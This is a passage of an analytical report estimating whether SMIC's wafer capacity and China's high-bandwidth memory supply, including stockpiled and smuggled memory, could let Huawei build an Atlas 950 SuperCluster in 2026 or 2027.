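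If the 30% and 50% estimates refer to single dies, the same process would yield about 48% and 66% at the Ascend 950's size. But those estimates are for N+2, and N+3 is newer and harder to run, so its yield may well be lower. For N+3, a market analysis reposted in the online forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* gives only the minimum yield Huawei needed to mass-produce the 950, which was 50%. On this evidence, 50% is a reasonable middle assumption for 2026, and 30% is a cautious one.

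### How many wafers SMIC can process

Patel and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and use its capacity forecasts, which they call conservative. CSIS's figure is a target that its industry sources attributed to SMIC. The lowest estimate comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, and TrendForce relayed it in *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). That estimate covers all of China and is presumably monthly. TMTPost gives a target without a source.

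| Estimate | Advanced wafers a month | Time to process 18,300 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, via TrendForce (all of China, early 2026) | under 20,000 | at least 4 weeks |
| CSIS, via Wccftech (target for end of 2025) | 50,000 | 11 days |
| Patel and colleagues (SMIC, 2026) | 60,000 | 9 days |
| TMTPost (target for end of 2026) | 70,000 | 8 days |

The estimates may differ partly because Nikkei's sources described output, while Patel and colleagues estimated capacity. A factory can install machines long before it runs them at full speed. None of these estimates separates N+3, which the Ascend 950 needs, from the older N+2. If N+3 accounted for only 5,000 wafers a month, one cluster would take nearly four months of that output at 50% yield and six months at 30%.

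Other factories could add to the supply, but probably not much before 2027. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing both processes to its rival Hua Hong at the government's direction. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (heise online) mentions several thousand wafers a month at Hua Hong by the end of 2026.

Huawei's own network of factories is harder to assess. In 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports that it could out-produce SMIC within a year. But in February 2026, Nikkei's sources said several Huawei-linked companies were still preparing to make advanced chips.

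### Huawei's share

The most specific figure for Huawei's share of SMIC's wafers is 43%, from the TMTPost column, whose pseudonymous author gives no source for it. The column equates 43% with 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month, but 15,000 is 21% of 70,000 and 43% of 35,000. The column's figures for Cambricon, a rival designer of AI chips, also fit a total of about 35,000, since it equates 3,000 to 4,000 wafers with 9% to 11%. The author probably took the shares from one estimate and the total from another. The shares also apply to N+2. The 15,000 figure is therefore a rough indication at best.

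Some of Huawei's wafers go into phones. Huawei said in October 2026 that it had shipped over 100 million products with Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If most of these processors have a die of about 140 square millimetres, the size that Ahmad and Wagner measured, and 70% of the dies work, making them has used an average of 7,000 to 9,000 wafers a month. The newest Kirin may need more silicon, because Huawei now stacks part of its circuitry in two layers.

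If the 15,000 wafers cover everything Huawei makes at SMIC, as the column implies, about 6,000 to 8,000 a month would remain for AI and server chips. One SuperCluster would use all of that supply for two to three months at 50% yield, or four to five months at 30%. On Nikkei's lower estimate, a 43% share would be at most 8,600 wafers a month. To build one SuperCluster, Huawei would then have to give up nearly all its phone chips for at least two months at 50% yield, or three and a half months at 30%.

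### What one cluster would displace

A wafer shortage alone would not stop Huawei from filling one SuperCluster. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei could use with the memory it had. That would be about 2.5 million dies, each much larger than a 950 die. Bloomberg reported a smaller plan of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. One cluster would use about two thirds of those.

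SMIC can no longer start dies in time for a cluster due to run this year. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. If compute wafers take about as long, SMIC would have had to start the last ones for this cluster by the end of July.

SMIC also has little idle capacity. It used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). That figure includes its older processes, but competition for the advanced ones is intense. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call advanced capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. Cambricon planned to more than triple its output in 2026, but TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025)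 that competition for N+2 wafers could prevent this. Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

The 18,300 wafers needed for one cluster could instead make about 5.7 million phone processors, or two to three months of Huawei's average Kirin shipments. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could make fewer phone processors without leaving China short of phones, because other Chinese phone makers can still buy processors from TSMC. Huawei's phone business would still lose sales.

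Huawei could also take dies from the Ascend 950PR, which uses the same compute silicon. Epoch AI expects about 750,000 of those chips in 2026, and diverting enough dies for a SuperCluster would cut that number by about 70%. The Ascend 960DT is due in early 2027 and, according to Epoch AI, will also need N+3 wafers. Huawei would then have to choose between making 950DTs for a cluster and making the chip that replaces them.

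## Whether there is enough high-bandwidth memory

Huawei almost certainly lacks the HBM to fill an Atlas 950 SuperCluster in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate of this year's Ascend 950DT output is 61% of the chips needed for one cluster, and those chips would carry only 41% of the memory in the announced design. SMIC could make the compute dies in a few months, so memory is the tighter limit. The Chinese government seems to agree, since Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography tools.

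### Why the 950DT needs HBM

The 950DT reads its 144 gigabytes of memory at 4 terabytes per second, while the 950PR reads its 128 gigabytes at only 1.6.

The difference matters most in decode. For every token it generates, a chip must read the parts of the model it holds, along with stored data about the text so far. If that comes to 100 gigabytes, reading it takes the 950DT 25 milliseconds, which limits each user to 40 tokens per second. The 950PR takes 62.5 milliseconds, which limits each user to 16. In prefill, a chip works on many tokens of the prompt at once and uses each byte it reads in many calculations, so slow memory slows it down much less.

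HBM is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and gets its speed from thousands of tiny wires that link it to the compute dies through a shared silicon base. The 950PR probably doesn't use HBM. Epoch AI notes that in a purported picture of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. It thinks they look like LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory that Chinese factories were already making in large volumes in early 2026.

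### Who makes Huawei's memory

Huawei calls the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0 and presents it as its own, but does not say who makes it. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, that Huawei was shipping HBM "without a named source".

Huawei designs HBM. A paper on one of its designs is in the provisional programme of ISSCC, a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The design has twice the density of data pins of the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). With more pins, slower memory dies could deliver the same bandwidth, which would suit Chinese factories. However, a conference paper is not evidence that the memory is being produced in volume.

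Huawei may also be trying to make its own memory. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), a TechRadar article, relayed claims that Huawei is building DRAM factories with SwaySure, a state-controlled company in Shenzhen. Huawei denies this. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT's memory comes from two other Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and XMC, and from smuggling.

### The foreign stockpile

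The United States announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Chinese companies had expected the controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that they acquired 13 million stacks in all, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which supplied 7 million of those in the weeks between announcement and enforcement. Epoch AI uses the same total, so its figure is not independent confirmation. A teardown found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the Ascend 910C, which supports the general account but does not confirm the number of stacks.

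Whatever its exact size, this stockpile is of little use for a SuperCluster. It consists largely of older HBM2E memory in 16-gigabyte stacks. The 910C uses eight of these stacks to reach 128 gigabytes and 3.2 terabytes per second. The 950DT has room for only four stacks, according to Huawei's documentation. Four HBM2E stacks would give it 64 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes per second, no faster than the 950PR.

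Epoch AI therefore assigns the remaining stacks to the 910C. It assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei, subtracts what Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used, and estimates that the rest is enough for another 280,000 of these chips. It expects the stacks to run out in 2026.

### CXMT and XMC

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). It has much less experience with HBM. Reuters' sources said in late October that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E, the most advanced type it makes, was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader.

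One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If CXMT's losses all came from stacking, a 25% yield on eight-layer stacks would mean each layer had an 84% chance of success. At that rate, only about 12% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

This may explain why Huawei lists a second version of the 950DT, with 96 gigabytes and the same bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that this version has four stacks of eight layers, while the 144-gigabyte version has four stacks of twelve. It assumes that every 950DT shipped in 2026 is the 96-gigabyte version, since CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing the shorter stacks.

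Speed is another difficulty. Each stack in a 950DT must supply 1 terabyte per second, while standard HBM3 reaches about 0.8 and HBM3E about 1.2. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E. Such memory might leave a 950DT short of its advertised bandwidth, unless Huawei's own design makes up the difference.

One SuperCluster needs about 2.1 million working stacks, four for each chip. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make around 2 million in 2026. Even with no losses in packaging, Huawei would have needed practically all of them for one cluster.

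XMC is smaller than CXMT, and there is less evidence about it. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of XMC's HBM goes to Huawei.

### Smuggled memory

One known way to get HBM into China is to package it with a processor that doesn't work and export the result as a finished chip. Patel and colleagues alleged that CoAsia and Faraday had supplied HBM this way, but by September 2025 believed that this trade had stopped and that other sources might remain. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that decoy processors and routes through Hong Kong were still bringing HBM into China in November 2026.

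Epoch AI estimates the volume from the same two companies' monthly revenue. It treats revenue above the normal level as sales of restricted HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumes that Huawei receives 80%. For 2026, this gives enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, an estimate that Epoch AI calls "highly speculative".

The result depends heavily on the assumed price. Reuters' sources said HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the true price were $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to memory for only 27,000 chips. But the method leaves out any smugglers other than the two companies, so the real total could be higher.

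### The count for 2026

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei makes 1.5 million chips in 2026: 750,000 Ascend 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 older 910Cs, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. The 910C figure is higher than the 280,000 from the stockpile because HBM smuggled in 2025 left more of the old stacks unused. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but the matching total is little evidence for the 950DT figures, since half of it is Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR.

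The 240,000 figure is based on SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT would devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026. The model assumes Huawei gets 75% of the output. It takes five months to go from memory wafer to finished chip, so the chips completed in 2026 depend mostly on wafers started before August, when CXMT was still far below 30,000 a month.

These assumptions about when CXMT expanded and how long its chips take to reach Huawei reduce the 2026 figure by a factor of four. If CXMT had run 30,000 wafers a month all year and Huawei had received the chips without delay, the same model would give about 960,000 950DTs, almost enough for two clusters.

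| Source of HBM | 950DTs in 2026 | Share of one cluster's chips | Memory at 96 GB per chip | Share of one cluster's memory at 144 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 46% | 23.0 petabytes | 31% |
| Smuggling | 80,000 | 15% | 7.7 petabytes | 10% |
| Total | 320,000 | 61% | 30.7 petabytes | 41% |
| Needed for one SuperCluster | 524,288 | 100% | – | 100% (75.5 petabytes) |

The last column is the fairer test of what Xu announced. A cluster of 96-gigabyte chips would still have a peak of 524 exaFLOPS, because memory capacity does not affect that figure, but it would hold a third less data than a cluster of 144-gigabyte chips. If Huawei put the same 30.7 petabytes of memory into 144-gigabyte chips, it could make about 213,000 of them.

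Bloomberg reported a similar range, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Outlook Business' summary, shortages of advanced memory and other components could limit 950DT output to the "low hundreds of thousands" in 2026. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) summarized the same report with a looser Chinese expression that could mean anything up to several hundred thousand. An output of 320,000 would be at or slightly above the top of Bloomberg's range. Because Bloomberg relied on sources and Epoch AI on a supply model, their rough agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

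Several customers would have to share these chips. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 would use half of them, other large Chinese companies have placed orders, and Huawei wants to export small quantities. Prices also reflect the shortage. Reuters reported that Huawei and three Chinese rivals have raised the prices of current and coming AI chips by 20% to 50%, as memory costs made it harder to expand production.

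### When enough chips could accumulate

Epoch AI does not give a chip count for 2027, but its inputs can be used for a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to reach 55,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and Epoch AI lowers Huawei's share of the memory to 70% as other Chinese designers compete for it. If capacity grows steadily and yields stay the same, Chinese HBM would be enough for 800,000 to 1 million 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each in 2027. With 144 gigabytes each, it would be enough for 550,000 to 650,000, slightly more than one SuperCluster needs.

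The table shows when 524,288 chips could exist under these assumptions, with no smuggling after 2026. The 96-gigabyte row includes the 320,000 chips from this year. The 144-gigabyte row starts from zero in January 2027 because Huawei can't add memory to a finished chip.

| Version of the 950DT | If every chip goes to one cluster | If one cluster gets half |
|---|---|---|
| 96 GB | spring 2027 | late 2027 |
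| 144 GB | late 2027 | mid-2028 |

Both columns assume that Huawei puts all its Chinese HBM into the 950DT, which it does not plan to do. The Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, has 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Each one uses as much memory as two full 950DTs or three of the smaller version. If half of the 2027 supply went to the 960DT, the rest would supply around 300,000 full 950DTs, less than 60% of the number in one cluster.

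The newer 960DT has twice the computing power and twice the memory of the 950DT, so a given supply of memory would provide the same peak performance with either chip. The 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT would provide 50% more than the 960DT or the 950DT with more memory. But buyers who mainly want to generate text will prefer the 960DT because it has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT, and Huawei has little reason to hold back its best product to complete a cluster built from the older chip.

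### Signs of a faster ramp

Some evidence points to earlier dates. CXMT has begun "risk production" of HBM3E, making small quantities before the process is fully proven. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* called this a milestone that could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that mass production could follow in 2027. CXMT has also sent customers a revised version with changes meant to raise the yield.

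Better yields would help quickly, since CXMT would get more memory from wafers it is already processing. If the yield doubled at the start of 2027, to a level still below SK Hynix's, there could be enough 144-gigabyte chips for a cluster by about the middle of the year instead of the end. CXMT also has plenty of DRAM wafers it could convert to HBM. Even 30,000 a month would be under a tenth of its capacity, although Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet installed the equipment for a large conversion. Huawei's decision to bring the 960DT forward by three quarters also suggests that it expects more memory soon.

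The latest reports, however, suggest that CXMT is behind the path in Epoch AI's model, which would now require it to start about 28,000 HBM wafers a month. In late October, one of Reuters' sources expected only "limited production" of HBM3E over the following two months, and a month later Downing found that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume. CXMT could be making more of the older HBM3 than these reports suggest, and Huawei has some suitable memory, because its 950DT cluster in Shanghai is running. But that cluster's 1,024 chips need only about 4,100 stacks. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and the 2027 dates are more likely to slip than to come early.

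Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, according to Stan's summary of The Information's report. It probably wouldn't do so if it had enough. A client would need 75.5 petabytes for a full SuperCluster. That would cost about $1.1 billion at Epoch AI's $15 per gigabyte, and several times that at smugglers' prices. A buyer who could pay for half a million chips, at perhaps $20,000 each, might accept the expense. Finding the memory would be harder, since the cluster needs nearly ten times the smuggled HBM that Epoch AI assigns to all of Huawei's 950DTs in 2026.
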